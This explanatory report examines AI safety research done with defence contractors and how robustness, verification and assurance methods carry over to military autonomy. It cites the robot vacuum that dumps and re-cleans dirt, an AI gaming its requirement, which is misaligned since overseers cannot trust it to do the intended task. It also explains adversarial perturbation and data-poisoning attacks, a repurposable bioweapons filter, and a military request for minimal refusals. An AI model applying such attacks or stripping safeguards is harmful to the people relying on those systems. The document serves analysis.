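# Civilian AI safety research done with defence contractors, and its use in military autonomy

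## What dual use, AI assurance and military autonomy mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research develops methods for building, testing and monitoring AI systems so that people can rely on them. Most of these methods do not depend on what the system is for. A test that shows when people can trust an image-recognition program is as useful for a tool that warns air-traffic controllers of a vehicle on the runway as for one that picks out vehicles for a missile crew. Some companies that take part in the research sell both kinds of product. Defence contractors (companies that sell weapons or military systems, often alongside civilian goods) belong to civilian projects on trustworthy AI, including joint projects in France that took up generative AI in 2026.

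Arguments about such projects are hard to follow, partly because "safety" and "dual use" each have more than one meaning.

### AI systems and the research that makes them safe

Generative AI means models that produce text, images, computer code or plans. One example is a large language model (LLM) that turns a technician's notes into a maintenance report. Developers also build agents on such models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Older kinds of AI also matter here, above all classifiers, which sort images or radar signals into categories.

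Song and colleagues drafted their agenda for a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it several times in response to participants' comments. They limit AI safety research to technical work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and divide it into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A typical study measures how much a chatbot helps someone planning a cyberattack. The agenda focuses on general-purpose models, but engineers do similar work on narrow systems, such as a camera that detects people on a railway line.

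"Safety" has an older meaning in engineering, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces to the need to ensure that critical infrastructure and defence systems perform as they should. The paper ties this meaning to reliability, robustness and availability, and argues that the definitions now used in AI seldom overlap with it and may contradict it. A missile can be safe in the engineering sense if it does not explode on the launcher and flies where its operator sends it.

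Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when an accident or an adversary disturbs its inputs. A robust model that reads road signs still recognises a stop sign with snow on it, or one that someone has put tape on to fool it.

Verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those were the right requirements. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) phrase these as an engineer's questions: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" They describe a verification theorem as a conditional statement that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For an emergency brake, φ might be that the road is dry and any obstacle is at least 40 metres away, and ψ that the car stops before hitting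 it.

The car can still crash even if the theorem is correct. There may be ice on the road, which makes φ false, or the engineers may have written the wrong ψ. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It satisfies this requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. They add that no proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition against which to check ψ. The same proof procedure works for any φ and ψ that someone can write down, so it can be applied to a guided bomb as well as to a brake.

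In practice, engineers state much of φ as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they specify that a system should work and test that it does. For a delivery drone, these conditions could be daylight, light wind and a mapped suburb.

Song and colleagues use "assurance" for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, from specification through to verification. The word also refers to the evidence and argument this process produces to justify confidence in a system for a given use. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, gives a regulator its test results and failure analyses, with an argument for why they suffice. Because assurance is specific to a use, evidence about a runway camera is of almost no use in assessing a targeting camera, but a team that has learned to put together an assurance case for the runway camera knows a good deal about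 how to prepare one for the targeting camera.

### Military autonomy

Military autonomy means that machines perform military functions, including target selection, with little or no human input at the time. A drone that keeps following a vehicle and strikes it after losing its radio link has a high degree of autonomy. The term also covers non-lethal functions such as navigation and resupply.

Autonomy comes in degrees. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for approval before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless someone stops it. Russell and colleagues mention both as possible forms of meaningful human control, but leave open how to define such control and whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough for a ban. Generative AI adds borderline cases. An LLM that ranks possible targets for an officer formally leaves the choice with the officer, but little of that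 choice remains if the officer approves each target within seconds.

### Two meanings of dual use

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The term has since taken on two meanings. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares them, taking one from US export law and the other from biology.

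In export law, *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications that also has military, terrorist or mass-destruction applications. It is a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* gives the European Union's simpler definition, which covers items, including software and technology, that serve both civil and military purposes. This report calls this meaning civil-military dual use, and the term implies no blame. A diesel engine that fits both tractors and troop carriers is dual-use regardless of who buys it.

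The meaning of dual use in biology goes back to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report describes the dilemma that the same techniques can serve both human betterment and bioterrorism. Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit it with the definition of dual-use research of concern that a US biosecurity advisory board adopted in 2007. The definition covers research that, on current knowledge, "could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies" that someone could directly divert, or that threaten public health, agriculture, wildlife, flora, the environment or national security.

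The committee's recommendations rest on a list of seven classes of experiment that the National Academies, the Research Council's parent body, wanted reviewed. They include experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or turn a biological agent into a weapon. The committee was concerned that thieves might take dangerous agents from a laboratory and that published results might help someone create new ones. AI safety methods raise mainly the second danger, because people can learn a proof technique from a journal without stealing anything.

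Research of concern thus has a threshold that civil-military dual use lacks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis show why it needs one with the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though it would be strange to hold their manufacturers responsible. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. A later US policy, reproduced in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, narrows the category further, to results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* warns that new federal requirements may have superseded this policy, but the phrase is still a useful test of how directly results could be misapplied.

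The two meanings overlap in biology. The National Academies committee worried about "offensive military" uses as well as terrorism, and it had reason to, because the Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of such weapons, so an offensive military use of biology is misuse by definition. No comparable treaty covers military AI, and states can lawfully use AI for many military purposes, so anyone who calls the military use of a safety method "misuse" has to argue why it is.

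Under a third definition, looser than the other two and common in writing on technology and society, a technology is dual-use if its primary purpose is good, or at least not bad, and it has a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Boulanin and colleagues cite this definition, and *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) adopts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes close to it by defining "dual-use science" as research with beneficial applications that is open to misuse. The condition about intention is a problem when a defence contractor is a partner in the project, because at least one developer may have had the military use in mind from the start. A cleaner definition of research of concern is any well-meant research whose results could be used directly to cause serious harm, whoever misuses them.

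### Where safety research falls

AI safety research is dual-use in the civil-military sense. Russell and colleagues list autonomous weapons alongside autonomous vehicles and trading systems as developments that stirred interest in systems with strong robustness guarantees. A verification program meets the EU's general definition of dual use because it is software with both civil and military applications. Meeting that definition does not by itself determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

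It is much less clear that safety research is research of concern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that the label should cover work on powerful generative AI, and they adapt the seven biosecurity categories to LLMs. But they are worried about the models, and they recommend safety research as part of the remedy, including benchmarks for intentional abuse, independent testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and watermarks on machine-written text.

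Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment, the part of safety research that makes a model's behaviour match intended goals and values, is itself open to abuse because its methods don't determine whose goals those are. Their main evidence is that China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is good evidence that censors use the same techniques as safety teams, but weaker evidence that safety research made the censorship possible, since states filtered the internet by keyword long before chatbots existed.

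*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as an empirical question whether a given piece of alignment work raises the risk of misuse. The paper names robustness research as a good candidate for easing the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, and proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks. This is mildly reassuring about projects with defence contractors, which largely concern robustness and verification. But by misuse the paper means dangerous use by irresponsible or malicious actors, and an army that deploys a more robust targeting system may be neither irresponsible nor malicious.

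### Three test cases

A proof tool for neural networks takes a trained classifier *f*, an input *x* and a limit ε on how far the input may change. It searches for a proof that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, meaning that no change within the limit alters the classifier's answer. The calculation is the same whether the input is a photograph of a runway or an infrared image of a tank, which makes the tool a clear case of civil-military dual use. It is a poor candidate for research of concern, because it produces a theorem about an existing network, and a weapon would still need the network, a sensor and an explosive. However, when the proof fails, some tools return a counterexample, a slightly altered input on which the classifier errs. An attacker could use it to fool the classifier, though the owner could also use it to repair the classifier.

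Song and colleagues mention an external filter that stops questions about bioweapons before they reach an LLM. Such a filter commonly consists of a classifier and a policy on what to block. The classifier is dual-use in the civil-military sense, since an army could train it to keep its own chatbot from releasing secrets, but the policy is not, and a weapons laboratory would want it switched off. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, which a filter cannot check. He proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, and a defence ministry could presumably qualify.

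The filter is also the best candidate of the three for research of concern. Ball and Hackemann rate controls that operate while a model is running as easy to modify, requiring low to moderate expertise and little computing power, although the effect on the model is superficial. Changing the blocking policy is a minor modification, but it can turn a safeguard against bioweapons into a filter that blocks political history. The resulting harm is censorship, however, which has little to do with military autonomy.

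Suppose a laboratory publishes a target-recognition dataset of thousands of aerial images with labels for tanks and rocket launchers. Anyone who trains a classifier on it has part of a targeting system, so turning the result into a weapon takes little further work. The dataset still fits neither meaning of dual use well. If its only applications are military, it falls outside the US definition of a dual-use item, although BIS notes that the regulations also cover some purely military items. An army that trains a target recogniser on the dataset is using it as intended, so there is no misuse unless the data reach someone who should not have them.

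A civilian dataset of people and cars, made for camera drones, is harder to classify. Boulanin and colleagues report that drones built for farming and photography increasingly identify and track people, and that armed groups and states have quickly adopted these features in combat. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, opposes any weaponisation of its products, but states and armed groups have flown them in war on a massive scale.

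### Transfer and its importance

Transfer is the movement of a method, tool, standard or skill from civilian research into military systems. A method can have military applications without anyone having transferred it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote the weapons scholar Jonathan Tucker, who describes the step from civil to military use as one in which "social actors reinterpret the purpose of a technology". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that military systems increasingly rely on publicly available cloud computing, models and research staff, which blurs the line between civilian research and military systems. Evidence of transfer therefore has to come from contracts, products and careers.

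Even if an army is proven to have used a method from civilian research, it may be unclear how much the research mattered. The army might have developed the same method without civilian help. Better assurance might spare bystanders by exposing faults before a weapon enters service, or it might persuade commanders to field weapons they would otherwise have held back.

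## How AI safety projects with defence contractors are organised

A defence contractor can take part in AI safety work by sending an engineer to a standards group, or by training a model with an AI company on its own records of drone attacks. Both are co-development, which means that a contractor and at least one other organisation put staff, data or money into the same methods. Buying a finished product does not count. Four questions show how a project of this kind works:

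- Who pays for it?
- Who chooses the use cases, meaning the practical problems on which the partners test their methods?
- Who owns the results?
- Who may publish them?

How easily research moves into military use depends partly on who funds the project, who picks the use cases, who owns the results and whether they are published. A public funder can attach conditions to its money, and a company that picks the use cases can ensure the methods suit its own products. The owner of a result can build it into a weapon without asking its former partners, and any army can read a published method.

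### Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for "trust") was a French research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. It aimed to produce software tools for putting AI into critical products, those whose failure could seriously harm people or property. The launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million. The transport minister, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, said at the launch that €30 million of this came from a state investment programme. Large companies also contributed.

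Nine companies and four research organisations founded the programme. Four of the companies have large military businesses. Thales makes radars, missiles and air traffic systems, Naval Group builds warships and submarines, Safran makes engines for airliners and fighters, and Airbus sells civil and military aircraft. The other five were Air Liquide, Atos, Renault, Sopra Steria and Valeo. The research organisations were the CEA (France's atomic and alternative energy commission), the computer science institute Inria, and two technology institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. SystemX led the programme, which had more than 300 full-time posts at Saclay, near Paris, and in Toulouse.

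The partners chose which problems to work on within a theme set by the state. They named seven sectors where they would first apply the tools, including defence. *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) lists six use cases they had begun work on by October 2021. Four were understanding a scene from camera images, inspecting welds, predicting demand for liquid air and carrying out visual inspections in factories. The other two, interpreting aerial photographs and keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding, have obvious military counterparts, though mapping agencies and delivery firms need these capabilities too.

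Thales worked on detecting "objects of interest" in aerial images. *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (IRT SystemX, 2024) reports that the company verified the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and used the programme's trust scores to evaluate and monitor performance. SystemX does not specify the objects, which could be cars on a flooded road or tanks in a field. The partners ran their tests within their own engineering systems, so Thales engineers were already using the methods at work and did not have to wait for a handover at the end of the programme.

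Two of the civilian companies also tested the methods on their own problems. Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles, but the system made mistakes at night and in bad weather. The company used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from the images and make night images look like daytime ones, and reached a precision above 98% without retraining the counting model. Renault had an AI system that inspected welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to rely on it for critical welds. The programme's tools let them evaluate the system's robustness and explainability, and how well it could be monitored in use. SystemX considers the methods suitable for similar technical problems in any industry.

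Companies also held senior positions in the programme. In 2024 Juliette Mattioli, an AI expert at Thales, was president of the steering committee, and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide was president of the executive committee. Contractor staff could also publish. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022), an open paper, presents results from the first year and reviews the whole process of engineering trustworthy machine learning. Two of its six authors worked at Thales.

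At launch, the programme planned to transfer usable results to the consortium's companies as soon as they appeared, and the partners expected a first version by the end of 2021. The programme opened its method and many of its tools to outside researchers and industry in March 2024, as a "digital common good". The members of this largely state-funded programme, including four companies with large military businesses, therefore had a head start of roughly two years. This is common in industrial research and does not imply a military motive.

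### The European Trustworthy AI Association

According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, the institute and large companies founded the European Trustworthy AI Association to keep the programme's results in use. The non-profit was registered in Brussels in September 2025. Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales had led a year of preparation, with support from the state investment plan France 2030.

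*Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) lists more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools among the assets the association took over. The partners had tried them on about a dozen use cases, from landing aircraft autonomously to judging the mood of social media posts. More than 30 organisations have joined, including defence companies, certification bodies and research laboratories from eight countries. The Montreal computer research institute CRIM is the first Canadian member.

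The members share the costs, and the association adjusts its releases to the priorities of their engineering teams. Ownership matters less than it did under Confiance.ai because the tools have open-source licences, which the association says "guarantee freedom of use". Contractors and foreign armies can use the tools without joining. Members also get influence over which tools come next, as well as training and expert support.

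They can also put problems to outside scientists through the association's open competitions. The sponsoring company provides a dataset, states what the system is for, and chooses the measures that make up an overall trust score. In the latest competition, a European car manufacturer asked for better detection of faulty welds. Scientists sent in more than a thousand entries over a few months, and the best score rose from 30 to 85. An arms manufacturer could presumably sponsor a similar competition on aerial images, and entrants would know only what the sponsor told them about the intended product.

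The association compares its work to two software engineering conferences that NATO's scientific council organised in 1968 and 1969, when large programs had become unreliable and expensive. The comparison is apt because a military alliance helped to establish a discipline that civilian companies then used widely, so good engineering practice can pass from military to civilian use as well as the reverse.

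### CSIA and generative AI

The tools from Confiance.ai were mainly for models with a narrow task, and they are harder to apply to large language models. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the British research network Responsible AI UK wrote with the association, explains that engineers have made significant progress in assessing narrow systems by stating an operational design domain, but that a general-purpose model has a vast and unpredictable range of uses. For example, the domain of a model that inspects welds can specify the lighting and the type of steel, but nobody can list every question that people may ask a chatbot.

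On 26 June 2026 SystemX announced "Trust in AI Systems" (CSIA), a project to work on this problem. According to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), it will last 48 months, until about mid-2030. The six industrial partners are Naval Group, Safran, Thales, the IT services company Sopra Steria, and two smaller firms, Octopize and Safenai. The academic partners are SystemX, Paris-Saclay University and ONERA, the state aerospace research agency, which answers to the Ministry of the Armed Forces. Other organisations can still join.

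Since 2021, Naval Group, Safran and Thales have gone from being three of the nine companies that founded Confiance.ai to being three of six. Renault, Valeo and Air Liquide, which had no comparable military business, have not joined so far, nor has Airbus. The change may reflect research budgets in the car industry more than the project's aims, but it leaves fewer partners with a purely civilian interest in the results.

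CSIA covers generative AI and hybrid AI. For generative AI, the companies want to design systems that are valid, transparent, secure and compliant with new rules and standards. Hybrid AI combines neural networks with physical models or logical reasoning. For example, a program that predicts a ship's course might use the equations of motion to correct a neural network's prediction. For hybrid AI, the partners aim for strict control over data and knowledge, and for guarantees of reliability, security and explainability.

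They also plan to extend the association's open-source catalogue, including with tools for describing an operational design domain, stating a system's intended purpose in technical terms, anonymising data, and handling robustness, uncertainty and monitoring together. The project is also meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, using a combination of "bespoke assets" suited to their own use cases. The results are therefore likely to include both a public catalogue and company-specific versions that stay in-house.

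The partners plan to test their methods on about ten use cases, of which SystemX has published three:

- a chatbot, built on language models, that answers questions about historical flight data, and on which the partners will demonstrate and evaluate trust properties
- a machine-learning tool that shows air traffic controllers the sequence of arrivals and departures in real time and helps them allocate runways
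- a model that ensures trust in a system for proposing maritime routes, which uses deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns by trial and error

All three published use cases are civilian. The air traffic case also has a civil market, since Thales sells an AI-assisted air traffic system that Singapore recently selected. But about seven use cases remain unpublished, and the announcement does not include a budget or a funder. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether any of the other cases is military, or whether any public money comes with a civilian-use condition.

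Thales' *Trustworthy AI* presents CSIA and the association as continuations of Confiance.ai. The company describes them alongside its work on reliable target detection for the Rafale fighter, but this alone does not show that the same methods were used in both.

### The Thales and CEA partnership

Thales and the CEA, two founders of Confiance.ai, have also worked together on an openly military project. In June 2024 they agreed to develop "trusted" generative AI for defence and security. The agreement lasts three years and is renewable, according to CEA-List's *Thales and CEA partner on trusted generative AI for defence and security*. The CEA contributes its knowledge of models that combine text, images, audio and electromagnetic signals. Thales provides knowledge of the defence sector and the staff of its AI accelerator, cortAIx.

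The main applications are intelligence and command. A model could extract information from websites, social media and battlefield sensors and summarise it for an analyst. In a joint operation, a model could turn an operator's intention into a sequence of actions and translate technical terms into the allies' languages. The partners want commanders to observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act more quickly. They describe the models as supporting human decisions and do not mention a model that selects or fires on targets by itself.

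Thales chooses the use cases, since the CEA is to develop language and vision models for the sectors and use cases that Thales targets. The partners aim to put AI into products for Thales's customers, who include armed forces. They have not announced a price or terms for ownership and publication.

Defence projects use much the same vocabulary as civilian ones. Alexandre Bounouh, the head of CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems, described its contribution as expertise "in AI safety and security". A summary that includes an invented enemy position is the same kind of failure as a chatbot's answer about a flight that never took place. Defence and civilian projects differ mainly in their customers and in how much of the work outsiders can see.

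### Frontier AI companies and contractors

The French civilian projects produce safety methods. American companies that build the most advanced models have mostly worked with contractors on applications, with safety as a requirement.

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and the military software platform Lattice. In their joint statement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies planned a narrow military use of AI, improving defences against hostile drones. They would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and explore how the models could combine urgent information and reduce human operators' workload. The companies called their commitment to AI safety and ethics a "cornerstone" and promised oversight and "technically-informed protocols". They named no tests or methods,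 so the statement is weak evidence that the partnership involved any safety research.

Meta's relationship with Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, is looser. Meta lets others download and adapt its Llama language models, so a contractor can do most of the work without Meta's staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Lockheed Martin was using Llama to generate code and analyse data, while the software company Oracle was adapting it to help technicians find faults in aircraft. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), Meta offered the models to allied countries and listed Lockheed Martin, Anduril and the data-analysis company Palantir among its partners. A 2026 trade article in Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, still names both pairings, OpenAI with Anduril and Meta with Lockheed Martin.

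AI companies also deal with the military directly. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The government blacked out many of the terms. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or decision-making. The department pays for the work and sets its purpose. All four agreements provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other.

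Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the documents include a military request for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests as a safety measure, but an army has legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or enemy weaknesses. The request shows that a military customer may want one part of safety research, such as reliability, and less of another, such as refusal training. It does not prove what OpenAI delivered.

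### Public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom

Governments have also brought contractors into safety work through public consortia. The largest belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

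The NIST membership list of 20 October 2026 has about 190 names, including Boeing, General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Palantir and the missile manufacturer RTX. The list also includes Anthropic, OpenAI, the New York Public Library, and groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The Department of Defense is not on the list, and the only government body listed is the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA.

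Members bring their own experts, data, models and facilities. They sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which US law allows a federal agency to contribute staff and equipment but no money. NIST can change the consortium's activities as government priorities change. The terms for joining now describe the consortium's aim as a measurement science for "super intelligence". NIST gives the agreement template only to qualifying applicants and the full list of activities only to members, so outsiders cannot check who owns the results or who may publish them.

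Most of the consortium's six task groups have general aims. One writes early drafts of standards for testing, verification and validation, which then go to private standards bodies. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST says this group's goal is the confident and effective use of language models for intelligence analysis. Intelligence analysts are therefore the group's first users, though hospitals would want the same problems solved.

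The British case has a more openly military purpose. The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference in November 2024. *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) reports that it started with more than £8 million of public money. Plexal, the innovation company that leads the laboratory's work with industry, lists the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, among the partners. The University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute carry out research.

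LASR says in *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* that its purpose is to strengthen national security and defence while supporting commercial advantage. It also says the government works with companies to turn research into "dual-use tools". Few of the other projects state such aims so directly. LASR agrees objectives and safeguards separately for each partnership and wants companies to commercialise the results.

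The companies LASR has supported are small. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* introduces three that Cisco and the government sponsored. Mind Foundry turns sensor data into information for defence and security customers. Tikos Technologies sells an assurance platform to defence, infrastructure and financial customers, and looks for faults by tracing activity inside a neural network. Secure Agentics monitors AI agents and intervenes if they behave in unintended ways. LASR was still active in 2026, when it posted a call on AI supply chains with a July deadline.

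### From loose to close military ties

The table orders the cases by their stated purpose, from the loosest connection with military use to the closest.

| Project | Stated purpose | Role of defence contractors |
|---|---|---|
| European Trustworthy AI Association | Open tools for any industry | Helped to found it and set priorities as members |
| CSIA | Trust in industrial AI; published use cases are civilian | Three of six industrial partners |
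| Confiance.ai | Critical products in seven sectors, including defence | Four of nine founding companies |
| NIST AI Consortium | AI measurement and adoption; one task group serves intelligence analysis | A handful of about 190 members |
| LASR | AI security for national security, defence and business | Small suppliers receive support |
| Meta and Lockheed Martin | Language models for national security | Adapts the model itself |
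| Thales and CEA | Generative AI for intelligence and command | Chooses the use cases |
| OpenAI and Anduril | Detecting and responding to hostile drones | Provides the training data and the defence system |
| Pentagon agreements with AI companies | Military advantage and decision-making | None needed, as the armed forces are the customer |

Some adjacent entries in the ranking could swap places. CSIA would move down if its unpublished use cases turned out to be military, and LASR might move up if most of its tools were eventually used to protect power stations.

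The table would be in quite a different order if it were sorted by contractors' influence, from least to most. The NIST consortium would be near the top, because Lockheed Martin has no more formal standing there than a university. The French civilian projects would move down, because Thales, Naval Group and Safran help choose the problems and can use the solutions in their own engineering departments. These companies can move a method from a civilian project to a military one without a contract, licence or publication that an outsider could trace.

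## Which robustness, verification and assurance methods carry over to weapons

Engineers who reuse a civilian method in a weapons project keep its procedure, such as an algorithm or a sequence of reviews, and replace whatever is specific to the civilian product. Sometimes they only need new training images, but sometimes they also have to change the requirements, the expected operating conditions, or what the system does when something goes wrong. The more they have to replace, the more the method depends on what the system is for.

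### Adversarial testing and training

An attacker can usually change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make a neural network give the wrong answer, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In an adversarial test, a tester looks for such changes before an attacker does. The tester calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and scales the total change back if it exceeds a limit *ε*. They repeat this until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

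Adversarial training runs the same search while the network is learning. For each image *x* with correct label *y*, the program finds the change *δ* that does the most damage. It then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the error on the altered image. In mathematical terms, it looks for

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *f* is the network with parameters *θ*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is. The procedure is identical whether *y* is "cyclist" or "tank". An army would need its own labelled images and its own limit *ε*, based on what an enemy could do to the scene or the sensor.

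Cohen and colleagues point out that when a network withstands a test of this kind, the tester usually knows only that one particular attack failed. Stronger attacks later broke many published defences. This weakness matters more in war than for a carmaker, who mostly has to worry about vandals putting tape on road signs, because a military opponent has its own laboratories and good reason to keep its best attacks secret.

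Whether a method carries over can depend more on the type of data than on whether the use is civilian or military. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), written by researchers at US Army, intelligence and defence laboratories, reports that most defences that perform well in computer vision and spam filtering have had limited success in defending computer networks. One likely reason is that an attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, but a malicious program must still run after being altered. A defence may therefore move more easily from an airport's runway camera to a military drone's camera than to the software that guards the airport's network.

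Shipp and colleagues also describe two kinds of attack that do not alter the input, so a limit on pixel changes does not protect against them. In a simulated race, an opponent fell over in unusual ways, which made a rival AI malfunction. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data. If the system keeps learning from live data, the attacker can do this gradually, so that no single change looks suspicious.

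### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing, one of the main techniques, builds a "smoothed" classifier from an ordinary one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
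2. Let the ordinary classifier label all the copies.
3. Return the most common label as the answer.
4. Use the counts to estimate a lower bound *pA* on the probability of the most common label, and an upper bound *pB* on the probability of any other label.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer then stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

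where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose also that the most common label has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The radius would be the same whether the label was "pedestrian" or "missile launcher", because the label does not appear in the formula.

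The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. When an attacker changes the image by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies moves by *d*. With two labels, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. The probability of the original label then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.75 when *d* is 0.3, and to 0.5 when *d* is 0.64, after which the other label could win. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier beyond these probabilities, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the same information.

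A radius of 0.64 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so in a greyscale image with 255 brightness levels, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The classifier they used for the radius of 3 recognised 44% of unaltered images, compared with 67% for the one they used at 0.5.

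A military user would have to train the original classifier on noisy military images, choose *σ*, and find enough computing power to label thousands of copies of each image, which is harder on a small missile than in a factory. The guarantee covers only whether the label stays the same under small changes to the image, not whether the label is correct. A classifier that consistently mistakes a school bus for a launcher can therefore be certified to keep making that mistake when the image changes slightly.

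Researchers have tried to improve the shape of the region that a robustness guarantee covers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise gives equal protection in all directions, and describes other kinds of noise that give differently shaped regions. It also mentions a line of work with negative results for smoothing. Better shapes would help both civilian and military users, because raindrops and camouflage netting don't change every pixel by the same small amount.

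### Formal verification of neural networks

Smoothing relies on random samples, so its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly and needs no sampling. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether any change within the limit can alter the answer, from conservative methods, which either prove that none can or are inconclusive.

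Many conservative methods work through the network layer by layer and calculate the range of values that each unit could take. A toy network shows how. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two outputs:

- "clear" = 2*a* − *b*
- "obstacle" = *a* + *b* − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

The network chooses the label with the higher output. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, and each may vary by 0.1, then "clear" lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and "obstacle" between 0 and 0.4. The lowest value of "clear" is above the highest value of "obstacle", so the network always chooses "clear" within these limits.

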